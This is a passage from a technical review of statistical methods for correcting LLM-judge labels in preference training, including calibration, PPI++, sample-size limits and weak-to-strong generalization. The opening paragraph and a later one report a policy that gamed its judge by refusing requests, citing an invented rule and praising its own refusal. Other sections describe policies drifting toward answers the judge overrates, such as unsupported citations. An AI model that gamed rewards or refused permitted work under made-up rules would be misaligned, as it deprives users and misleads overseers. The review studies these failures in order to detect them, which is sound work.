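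Even an unrelated judge can reward bad answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b. The policy learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. It earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, preferred its outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The researchers found this by reading the outputs. DPO on a fixed pool gives a policy less opportunity to find such tricks, but reading a few dozen answers from each run takes little time.

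### Comparing two policies with one calibration

A developer might try to correct the judge's scores using its measured error rates. This is riskier when comparing two models than when scoring one, because error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for the other's.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler shows how the error grows. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of answers from models A and B that the judge marks as good, and let J be the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. If both models share one calibration, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of B's lead is

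(p_B − p_A) / J

In the running example, J is 0.56. If the two policies are equally good but the judge's bias toward one style adds 3 points to B's score, dividing by J increases B's false lead from 3 points to 5.4.

Fiedler tested this with exam questions that have known answers. Mistral Large judged whether the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the correct answer. The shared calibration used only Qwen's answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

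| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, shared calibration puts the wrong model clearly ahead, and its estimate is further from the truth than the raw scores. The gap in J between Gemma's answers (0.09) and Qwen's (0.38) was a warning sign. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance, yet shared calibration still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost tied. PPI++ with human labels for both models did best, although its biology interval also misses the true lead.

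Policies trained with and without a length correction are likely to differ in answer length, the feature that causes the judge's errors, so using one calibration for both is especially risky. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, all with confidence intervals. When estimating the uncertainty of a comparison, the developer should also resample the two models' answers to each prompt as a pair.

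### How many human comparisons the test needs

The safest test is to show people an answer from each policy, in random order and without the policies' names. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximate number of comparisons as

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For a test at the usual 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. A win rate of 53% therefore takes 7.85 / (4 × 0.03²), or about 2,200 comparisons.

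| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 2,900 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |

With 600 comparisons and no ties, the smallest win rate the test can detect with 80% power is about 55.7%. If people call a quarter of the comparisons ties, as on Arena, 450 usable votes remain and the smallest detectable win rate rises to about 56.6%. At that tie rate, detecting a 53% win rate with the same power would take about 2,900 comparisons.

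So the test can need several times as many human labels as the correction. At the 2023 price of $0.67 each, 2,200 labels cost about $1,500, but labels that require careful fact-checking cost more. The expense is easier to justify if the developer plans to reuse the method.

If the corrected policy wins 52% of 600 votes, the 95% interval runs from 48 to 56%, which includes both slight harm and a useful gain. Lee recommends describing such a result as underpowered (the test was too small) rather than as evidence that the models are equal. He also suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. But the margin of error with 50 votes is about 14 points, so a pilot can rule out only very large differences. It is better to calculate n from the smallest improvement worth having.

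Comparing the policies directly also requires fewer votes. If people instead compared each policy with the starting model, detecting a three-percentage-point difference between the two win rates would take about 8,700 independent votes in total.

The judge can help detect smaller differences if people label a random sample of the same head-to-head comparisons. If the judge's labels were as informative as in the running example, PPI++ would lower the detectable difference for 600 votes from 5.7 to about 4.7 points. Detecting large differences takes far fewer labels. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, ranked three versions of a search system with 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments, and a test on real customers confirmed the ranking.

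### Signs of failure

Some failures show up before a full human test. For example, the error rate may not change in the group where the judge did worst. In the running example, that group is the comparisons where people preferred a much shorter answer. If a reward model trained on the corrected data still gets about two-thirds of them wrong, as the judge did, the correction has failed, even if overall accuracy has risen.

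An average can hide this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before the correction.

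Growing answer length is another warning sign, and measuring it takes no human labels. Some growth may be justified, since people in the running example also preferred the longer answer in 60% of large-gap comparisons. The policy trained on human labels alone gives a rough reference for how much. If the corrected policy's answers grow as much as those of the policy trained on AI labels, and much more than the reference, the correction probably hasn't removed the length bias.

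The clearest sign of failure is a reward that keeps rising while human preference doesn't. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that gave scores without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. A developer can check for this by having people compare answers from early and late in training. About 200 votes are enough to detect a ten-point drop.

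A correction can also replace one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty on length, which shortened its answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so the damage would not have been visible from that test alone. A fixed penalty is cruder than a correction fitted to human labels, but both need the same check. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the trained policy's answers. They surveyed 30 published studies of bias corrections, and none reported enough of these measurements to show that the correction had removed the bias without introducing another.

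## How much a verified set buys when the judge is weaker than the policy

A human check costs far more than an AI label, so a correction is most useful when it lets a few checks replace many. The size of this saving depends on how closely the judge's labels agree with people's. If the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, the corrected data are provably worth at most twice as many human labels as the developer collected.

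### The factor-of-two theorem

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved this limit for estimates of how good a model is. In their setting, each answer has a true score of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), which people can supply, and a cheaper score of 1 or 0 from a judge. The developer has both scores for a small random sample and only the judge's for a much larger one, and wants to estimate b, the share of answers that are good. If the answers are compared with another model's, "good" means that people prefer them, and b is the win rate.

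The sample efficiency factor is the variance of the estimate from human labels alone, divided by the variance of the estimate that also uses the judge. With a factor of 1.5, 600 human labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 900 human labels alone. Under the theorem, no number of AI labels can raise the factor above 2 if the judge's scores match the true ones at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are good. For example, this limit applies when the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge scores 80% of the model's answers correctly.

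The theorem covers only methods that are right on average whatever the judge's error rates are. It also treats the judge as a black box, so a method may use the scores but not the content of the prompts and answers. The human-labelled answers must be an independent random sample, which the January 2026 revision states explicitly. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where judging is much easier, a judge can be weaker than the model at the task and still label the model's answers well.

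If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion. It is 4 when the judge makes half as many mistakes and 20 when it makes a tenth as many.

### A sketch of the proof

The share of answers that are good, b, is unknown, and so are the judge's error rates on good and bad answers. The AI labels show only how often the judge calls an answer good, which gives one equation for three unknowns, so the remaining information has to come from human labels.

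Suppose the developer has unlimited AI labels and so knows exactly how often the judge gives each verdict. What remains unknown is how often people agree with each of the two verdicts, and only the human labels can show that. The remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the variation of human labels among answers with the same verdict. This is a share 1 − r² of their total variation, where r is the correlation between human and judge labels, so the factor is

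1 / (1 − r²)

Dorner and colleagues show that no permitted method can have lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. They calculate the Cramér-Rao bound, which is the smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimate, for the three unknowns and find that it equals the variance of PPI++ with that λ.

The second half of the proof limits r². The shortest route comes from their extension to judges that give probabilities. Let P be the chance that an answer is good, given the judge's verdict. Someone who guessed "good" with probability P would be wrong with probability 2P(1 − P), which is twice the variance that remains after the verdict. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is right no more often than the model, these guesses are too. The guesses are then wrong at least 1 − b of the time, and the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. The total variance is b(1 − b), so

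1 − r² ≥ [(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

The factor is therefore at most 2b, a tighter bound than the headline result. It can approach 2 only for a nearly perfect model, and it is at most 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time.

The limit is lower still if the model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others too. On yes-or-no questions, the two then disagree only where the model is right, so the judge marks down exactly the answers that make the model better than the judge. In this case the factor is at most 1.125, and the judge's scores rank such models in reverse order.

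### From agreement rate to effective sample size

The formula 1/(1 − r²) also applies when the theorem's condition fails, as it usually does for comparisons between two similar models. If people prefer each model's answers half the time, b is 50%, and any judge that beats guessing is right more often than that. The factor can then exceed 2, but only if the judge is accurate enough.

When people and the judge each choose either side half the time, r is twice the agreement rate minus one. The table shows the result with unlimited AI labels.

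| Agreement with human labels | r | Factor | What 600 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.24 | 1.06 | 637 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 1.15 | 689 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 1.46 | 875 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.56 | 938 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.78 | 1,667 |

The second row matches GPT-5.2's agreement with single Arena votes, and the third is the running example. The judge's agreement must exceed 85% to double the value of the human labels. In the running example, the PPI++ estimate matched about 900 labels, slightly better than the table, because the judge made most of its mistakes in one direction, which raises r a little.

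A finite pool lowers these figures. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective sample size as

m / [1 − r²(1 − m/N)]

where m is the number of human labels and N the total number of comparisons. With 600 human labels and 78% agreement, this is 769 for a total of 2,000 comparisons, 851 for 10,000 and 872 for 100,000. Beyond that, ten million more AI labels would add the equivalent of about two human ones.

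The quantity r² is also the share of human labels that the judge saves. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derived this in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* for comparisons of two systems, with r measured between human and automatic score differences. Because r is squared, even a judge that tends to disagree with people saves labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, and in its simulations the underlying formulas were accurate except with fewer than about 20 human labels.

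Arawjo used simulations to decide when a judge is worth using. At an r² of 0.4, the average factor was 1.57. At 0.2, the factor could be as low as 1.06, and Arawjo advises against using such a judge. For balanced labels, these r² values correspond to agreement rates of about 82% and 72%. The judge in the running example falls between them. A developer who has already paid for the AI labels can accept a weaker judge, since even a small gain then costs almost nothing.

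The agreement rate is a poor guide to the correlation r when one side usually wins. Xu and Sun examined the 5,360 Arena comparisons involving GPT-4-1106-Preview, which won 76% of them. GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters 72.05% of the time, which would give a factor of 1.24 if the labels were balanced. But r was only 0.1822, which gives a factor of 1.03. A judge that always picked GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed with the voters more often, but its labels would have carried no information. Developers should calculate r from the verified set rather than infer it from the agreement rate.

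### Savings found in practice

Dorner and colleagues tested their limit with models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they replaced the answer key with a judge's answers. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with experts' preferences. The best possible factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B, and on MMLU it was often much lower. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

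Using the judge's probabilities instead of its plain verdicts should help, because probabilities carry more information. On MMLU, with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, this consistently raised the factor. The factor stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and was slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B.

Newer judges can also give a factor far below 2 on human preferences. In the Arena comparisons that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-5.2's error rates imply a factor of about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.02 against Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. Each pair had fewer than 50 votes, so the real factors could be quite different.

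A judge may be better than the model on some topics even if it is worse overall, so treating those topics separately could exceed the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated a factor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama-3.1-405B, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. When they judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama-3.1-405B.

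In the running example, grouping the comparisons by length gap helps only a little, because two-thirds of them are in the group where the judge is of little use. When the answers have similar lengths, the judge errs 6% of the time, and each human label is worth about 4.4 labels if people are evenly split. When the length gap is large, each is worth only 1.16. If the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer answer, estimating the two groups separately raises the value of the 600 human labels from about 880 labels to 930 labels.

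### What the random-error assumption adds

Relabelling methods and loss corrections such as rDPO can seem to offer much larger gains than this because they assume the judge's errors are random. Under that assumption, the 100,000 AI labels in the running example are as useful for estimating a win rate as about 31,000 correct labels. Without it, adding them to 600 human labels is only as useful as having about 875 human labels.

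Both figures describe the same data, and the difference comes from assuming that the judge errs equally often whichever answer people prefer. Under this assumption, the judge's errors can shrink a lead but can't create one. If the judge picks the newer model in 53% of comparisons, people must prefer that model too, and dividing the 3-point lead by 0.56 gives its true size. Without the assumption, the whole lead could be bias, and only human labels can rule that out.

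Getting the larger figure requires restricting the judge's error rates in advance, for example by setting them equal. Chen and colleagues analysed the method that fits the win rate and both error rates to all the data at once by maximum likelihood, and found that without such a restriction it is exactly as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues used a milder restriction, a plausible range for each error rate, and got a correspondingly small improvement.

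Even if the errors are random, the figure of 31,000 holds only when people are evenly split or the developer knows the flip rate exactly. Otherwise, uncertainty about the flip rate adds uncertainty to the win rate. The table shows what the data are worth if the developer estimates the flip rate from 600 checks.

| True win rate | No assumption about errors, unlimited AI labels | Errors assumed random, 100,000 AI labels |
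|---|---|---|
| 50% | 875 | 31,000 |
| 60% | 865 | 5,400 |
| 70% | 830 | 1,400 |

The greater danger is that the assumption is wrong. In the running example, the judge errs in 10% of comparisons where people prefer the newer model and 34% of those where they prefer the older one. It picks the newer model 63% of the time. A developer who assumed that the judge flips 22% of labels at random would calculate a win rate of (0.63 − 0.22)/0.56, or 73%, with a margin of error of only about 3 points. People preferred the newer model in only half of the verified comparisons, so the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the judge's original 63%.

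A gap of 24 points between the two error rates is easy to see in 600 checks, but if both rates are near 22%, a difference of 6 points could easily be due to chance. A real difference of that size would shift the corrected win rate by more than 5 points, compared with a margin of only 0.6 points for 31,000 correct labels. Ensuring that the bias stays within that margin would take nearly 70,000 human labels, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the correction. A developer can therefore use the verified set to detect when the random-error assumption is badly wrong, but not to confirm the assumption closely enough to justify the precision claimed under it.

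*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows that an error model can produce impossible results. It applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to judges' accuracy scores, using each judge's separate accuracy rates for the two answer positions. Of the 35 corrected scores, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%.

Random errors are much less harmful, however. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly. GPT-4 was a more accurate judge, at 84%, but it reversed the ranking of a set of models constructed so that each was strictly better than the last.

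Real judges' errors appear to be correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted the accuracy of majority votes among identical judges by assuming that their errors were independent. The typical prediction was off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on another benchmark, PandaLM. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the gap to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Mixing judges from different model families didn't make their errors independent. The correlation shows that judges repeatedly get certain comparisons wrong, though these errors may be unrelated to any feature that matters for a given estimate.

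The same study suggests that stronger judges come closer to meeting the random-error assumption but still violate it. On LLMBar, the study's measure of bias towards answers with meaningless padding fell from 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models.

### Does the limit apply to training?

The theorem concerns the estimate of a single average, while training adjusts a whole model, but part of the result carries over directly. Among comparisons in which the model scores the first answer above the second by the same margin z, a human label for the first answer gives a loss of ℓ(z), and one for the second gives ℓ(z) + z. The average loss is therefore ℓ(z) plus z times the share of labels for the second answer. Estimating the loss means estimating that share, which is the problem in the theorem. So for a fixed model, no unbiased estimate that ignores content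 can beat the factor 1/(1 − r²).

At the start of DPO, the policy gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, so a comparison's gradients under the human and AI labels are identical if the labels agree and opposite if they disagree. If the judge's mistakes are no more common where gradients are large, and the average gradient is small compared with the spread, the correlation between the two sets of gradients is again about 0.56 at 78% agreement. Residual correction with the best λ then gives gradients as precise as those from about 1.46 times as many human labels.

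More precise gradients have been proved to give a better model only in simple cases. Xu and Sun derived the large-sample variance of models fitted with a filtered version of the PPI++ loss, for a family that includes logistic regression and Bradley-Terry reward models that learn weights on fixed features. In their formula, the labels affect the variance only through the gradients, so if the judge tracks people's preferences equally well on every feature, the learned weights become more precise by the same factor as the gradients.

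For a language model with billions of weights, there is an argument for the same conclusion but no proof. The DDPO bound supports the conclusion, because a larger pool doesn't reduce the error of DDPO's correction. But it is an upper bound on one method's error, so it doesn't establish that every other method is equally limited.

There are good reasons to think training can do better. The most important is that a policy, unlike a black-box estimator, reads the prompts and answers and can draw on its earlier training. If it can already distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones, a few hundred labels may be enough to teach it that people want sound proofs, with no need to estimate each preference separately.

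Chen and colleagues extend their estimator to use the content of each comparison as well as the judge's label. The r² in the factor then becomes the share of variation in human labels that the content and the judge's label predict together. If the two together predicted the human label correctly 90% of the time, the factor would be 2.78, even if the judge's label alone matched it only 78% of the time. How much a particular policy's knowledge adds has to be measured.

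Xu and Sun's filtered method shows that the text of a comparison can help in evaluation. They trained a classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human vote, then used the judge's labels only where it predicted agreement. With 100 to 500 human labels on the comparisons with GPT-4-1106-Preview, this gave a clearly lower error than the human labels alone, while PPI++ barely improved on them. Training the classifier also requires comparisons labeled by both humans and the judge, which adds to the human effort.

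Some evidence from training suggests that the gain can exceed the formula's factor. For four of five models, training on Galatolo and Beloucif's 500 spread labels worked better than training on 1,000 original ones. The smallest model's labels were 58% accurate, and at that accuracy the formula gives a factor of only 1.03. Another language model compared the policies, so the result may not match human preferences.

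Training also doesn't need an unbiased estimate. The theorem doesn't cover methods that add a little bias but greatly reduce variance, and these can produce a better policy. For example, a reward model that estimates every difference in reward between answers at half its true size still ranks the answers correctly.

A further argument for optimism is that a policy can share what it learns across subjects. Suppose the judge misses factual errors in 30% of legal comparisons and 10% of cooking comparisons. A policy that represents correctness the same way in both subjects learns it from all the labels together, so the scattered legal mistakes mostly average out. But the policy also represents length the same way in both, so if the judge prefers long answers in both subjects, the policy learns that preference just as efficiently.

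In training, the judge's mistakes are effectively random if they follow no pattern the policy can learn. A more capable policy can use more knowledge to counteract the judge's errors, but it can also learn subtler patterns in them. Experiments with weak labellers and strong students can show which effect is larger.

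## What happens to the correction as the policy outgrows its judge

Every correction described so far is estimated from the judge's errors on one set of answers. Many developers train in rounds, where the improved policy writes new answers, the same judge labels them, and training continues. A correction measured in the first round is then applied to answers that no person has checked.

### Stale flip rates

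Suppose the judge reverses 22% of labels in the first round and 40% in a later one, but the developer keeps rDPO's flip rate set to 22%. By the formula for a wrong flip rate, training in the later round then behaves like uncorrected training with 32% of the labels reversed. The table shows the lead that the model learns for an answer with a true lead of 2.

| Flip rate in the loss | Judge flips 22% | Judge flips 40% |
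|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 22% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 40% | grows without limit | 2.0 |

The stale correction still does better than none, and the better answer stays ahead. The damage is worse if the new errors are concentrated in some of the comparisons. For example, the flip rate could stay at 22% in half of the comparisons and rise to 58% in the other half, which also averages 40%. In the second half, most labels favour the worse answer, and correcting for 22% raises the effective error from 58% to 64%, because rDPO enlarges the lead of whichever answer most labels favour.

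The flip rate can rise even if the judge doesn't change. In an earlier example, the judge erred on 42% of hard comparisons and 17% of easy ones, and a fifth of the pool was hard. A better policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, so more of its comparisons are hard. If hard comparisons made up 92% of the pool, the flip rate would reach 40%.

Updating the estimated flip rate removes the bias but not the noise. At a flip rate of 40%, 100,000 AI labels with random errors carry about as much information as 4,000 correct ones, compared with 31,000 at 22%.

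Residual correction also becomes outdated, and it can overcorrect. In the large-gap comparisons, it subtracts 24 percentage points from the rate at which the labels favour the longer answer. If the judge picked the longer of two new answers 65% of the time and people still did so 60% of the time, the old correction would lower the judge's 65% to 41%, and the policy would learn to prefer short answers.

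### How judges cope with newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose when newer models write the answers. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. An older group of models, including Gemma 2 9B, solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and a newer group, including Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42 to 50%. Each comparison paired a right and a wrong solution from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style.

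Three judges were each trained in three ways on the older models' solutions. All nine trained versions did worse on the newer models' solutions to the same problems, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The same three judges without this training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer solutions seem harder to judge, not just unfamiliar, perhaps because a better model's mistakes are less obvious. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge is right in both answer orders, so these scores don't translate directly into flip rates.

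Retraining the judges on newer solutions raised their scores on such solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older solutions, the retrained judges scored at most 3.3 points lower than the original ones, and some improved. How much a judge's score drops on newer answers also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, the drop was only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

Judges also do worse on new prompts. In 17 of 18 tests on mathematics, they scored 2 to 10 points lower on new problems than on new solutions to problems they had trained on. A developer who measures the flip rate on the judge's training prompts will probably underestimate the rate on new ones.

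These losses are much smaller than a jump in the flip rate from 22% to 40%. If the flip rate rose by six points to 28%, a correction set for 22% would still work fairly well, and the model would learn a lead of 1.4 instead of 2. But the models that wrote these solutions had not been trained on the judges' verdicts, and a policy trained on them can be harder to judge.

### Training favours answers the judge overrates

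The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose 1% of the original answers cite a source that doesn't support the claim, and the judge overrates such answers by 1 point. With β at 0.25, their odds grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and their share rises from 1% to 36%.

A verified set of 600 comparisons would include only about 12 with one of these answers. An estimate of the judge's error rate on those 12 would have a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points, so the developer could easily miss the problem before training and end up with a policy that often gives such answers.

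This selection gets worse as the policy improves. In a simple model, the judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and training keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer is on average 1.25 points better than a typical one, and the judge overrates it by another 1.25. If the quality of the policy's answers varies only half as much, the chosen answer is just 0.4 points better and the judge overrates it by 1.6. A check of randomly drawn answers would find no bias in either case, because the errors average zero until training selects among them.

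The policy mentioned earlier, which learned to refuse requests and cite an invented rule, is an extreme result of the same process. Such answers would have been rare or absent in any verified set drawn before training.

### Why reweighting old checks fails

A developer could try keeping the old verified set and giving more weight to comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's, as Xia and colleagues do with clipped density ratios in DIPO.

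The unsupported citations example shows why reweighting the old comparisons breaks down. If the current policy writes both answers in each new comparison, an old comparison gets a weight of 23 if one of its answers has an unsupported citation and 0.42 if neither does. The 12 comparisons with a weight of 23 then make up over half of the correction, and the 600 verified comparisons are about as informative as 42 equally weighted ones. In one out of eight new comparisons, both answers have an unsupported citation. The verified set almost certainly contains no such pairs, so reweighting can't make up for their absence.

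Capping the weights hides the problem. With a cap of 5, the 600 checks appear to be equivalent to about 236 equally weighted ones. But comparisons with one unsupported citation make up 46% of the new comparisons and receive only 19% of the total weight, so the correction mostly reflects the old policy's answers. This example understates the problem, because real weights depend on the probability of every token rather than a single feature.

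*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found this pattern when ranking five policies on 4,961 Arena prompts, with GPT-5 rather than people supplying the trusted labels. When old answers from one policy were reweighted by raw density ratios, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the number of answers. Stabilising the weights raised this to over 80%, but the method still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, no better than chance. When each policy wrote fresh answers and a calibrated judge scored them, 94% of pairs were ranked correctly.

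They attribute the failure to missing coverage. For policies that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19 to 49% of the old answers were typical of what the new policy would write. The study concerns evaluation, but DIPO's bias estimate depends on the same kind of ratio. New answers cost little to generate, so a developer usually has little reason to reweight old ones. Most of the expense is in getting trustworthy labels for the new answers.

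### Strong models trained on weak labels

A strong policy might learn what people want even from a weak judge, since it can already recognise many good answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured how much of the performance gap the strong model recovered. If the labeller is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels, a strong model that scores 70% after training on the weak labels has recovered half of the gap.

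The strongest models often recovered more than half of the gap on language classification tasks. On reward modelling, the task closest to preference training, they usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. These results come from models no newer than the GPT-4 generation, but they set the pattern for later experiments.

When the labeller was much weaker than the student, the reward model's accuracy rose and then fell as the model learned the labeller's mistakes, even within a single pass over the data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because finding the peak requires true labels, but a verified set would supply some. In the example above, however, 5% of the gap is one point of accuracy, while accuracy measured on 600 comparisons has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points.

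Larger students agreed with their labellers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, so capability seems to help a model resist some errors. The labellers were small language models, though, and a current judge's errors may be easier for a policy to learn.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether a student model's gains over its labeller carry over to other data. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama and 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen labellers on true preferences from one dataset, then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models from the same families, the students, on the labellers' labels. The table shows how many percentage points the Llama student gained over its labeller on the dataset it trained on and on two others about the same broad quality.

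| Training data | Same dataset | Two other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | +1.5, +4.8 |
| Anthropic, helpful | +3.1 | +4.6, +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.7 | +5.8, +0.6 |
| Anthropic, harmless | +3.1 | +2.0, 0.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.9 | +2.7, +2.3 |
| RAIL | +1.0 | +2.4, +2.0 |

Gains on the training dataset did not reliably predict gains on other datasets. The student gained 3.1 points on Anthropic's harmlessness data but did no better than its labeller on RAIL. A student trained with a version of the loss that also rewards its confidence gained 3.3 points on the training dataset but did slightly worse than the labeller on RAIL.

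With plain training, students trained on weak labels fell short of models trained on true labels by 1.0 point on their own dataset and 6.4 points on others. Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points. The rest remained when the student trained on true labels from the original dataset, so correcting every label would have left most of the gap. Le and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original model. It raised the smallest positive gain in the table from 0.6 to 4.4 points, but it didn't help in every case.

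If the human-verified comparisons come only from the training data, the correction can appear successful even if the reward model works poorly on other prompts. Some of the comparisons should come from prompts the policy will face in use.

### Confident labels from very small models

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report much better results with labellers of only 125 million and 500 million parameters. They trained each labeller on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had it label the rest. Their method, CW-PO, multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight based on the labeller's confidence. The weight is 0 if the labeller gives both answers a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.6 if it gives one answer an 80% chance, and close to 1 if it is almost certain.

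The 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 68.8% on average, compared with 66.4% for DPO on all the human labels. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 70.6%, compared with 65.1%. In a separate test, the researchers kept only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence and used plain DPO. This also beat human labels, by 70.0% to 65.7% for the smaller policy and 66.9% to 60.4% for the larger one.

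The scores show how often a separate reward model rated the trained policy's answer above one from the same policy before preference training. They are evidence that training moved the policy towards answers this reward model rates highly, but they can't show whether people would agree or whether one trained policy is better than another. The policies had different starting points, because each had first learned to imitate the answers that its own labels marked as preferred. A policy that started out worse could therefore score higher because it had more room to improve. Each result comes from a single run.

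Another result from the same study suggests that the metric is not very sensitive to label quality. The labeller from an older method agreed with people on only 52.6% of Anthropic's comparisons, barely better than chance. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained on its labels scored 81.4%, while one trained on human labels scored 78.8%. A policy can't have learned more about human preferences from near-random labels than from human ones, so something else in the training must have raised the score.

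The method also needs far more human labels than a small verified set contains. Thirty percent of Anthropic's data is about 21,000 comparisons. With 10%, or about 7,000, the smallest labeller's accuracy on the combined data fell from 62% to 57%.

### Confident mistakes where the labeller is unsure

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models in four ways on two datasets and counted the errors where the strong model was confident but its weak labeller was unsure. These errors made up 45.7% of the strong model's total in one of the eight settings and between 0.2% and 16.2% in the other seven.

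They call these cases blind-spot deception, but the measure does not test for intent. It counts the labeller as unsure whenever the labeller assigns the better answer a probability between 25% and 75%. Because this range is so wide, the measure may mostly reflect how confident the strong model is. That would fit their finding that the errors were most common where the strong model's confidence varied most, although eight settings are too few to establish a general rule.

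If the pattern holds, some of the policy's worst errors come from comparisons where the judge's labels carry little information. People would find some of these comparisons by checking the judge's least confident labels. The study doesn't test this or any other remedy.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests a correction measured on a verified set with a policy clearly stronger than its judge. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Le and colleagues used such a correction, and Osooli and colleagues only diagnosed errors. The DDPO test with a real judge corrected the labels, but its judge (1.7 billion parameters) and policy (1.5 billion) were about the same size.

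The closest case is a version of CW-PO that uses the rDPO loss to train policies of 13 and 14 billion parameters. It averaged 62.7% and 77.3%, compared with 56.3% and 73.5% for rDPO on human labels. But Afzali and colleagues set the flip rate to 10% without measuring it, while their labellers disagreed with people on 31 to 37% of Anthropic's comparisons. The right rate may be below 31 to 37% because CW-PO gives the most weight to confident labels, but measuring it would require human checks weighted in the same way.

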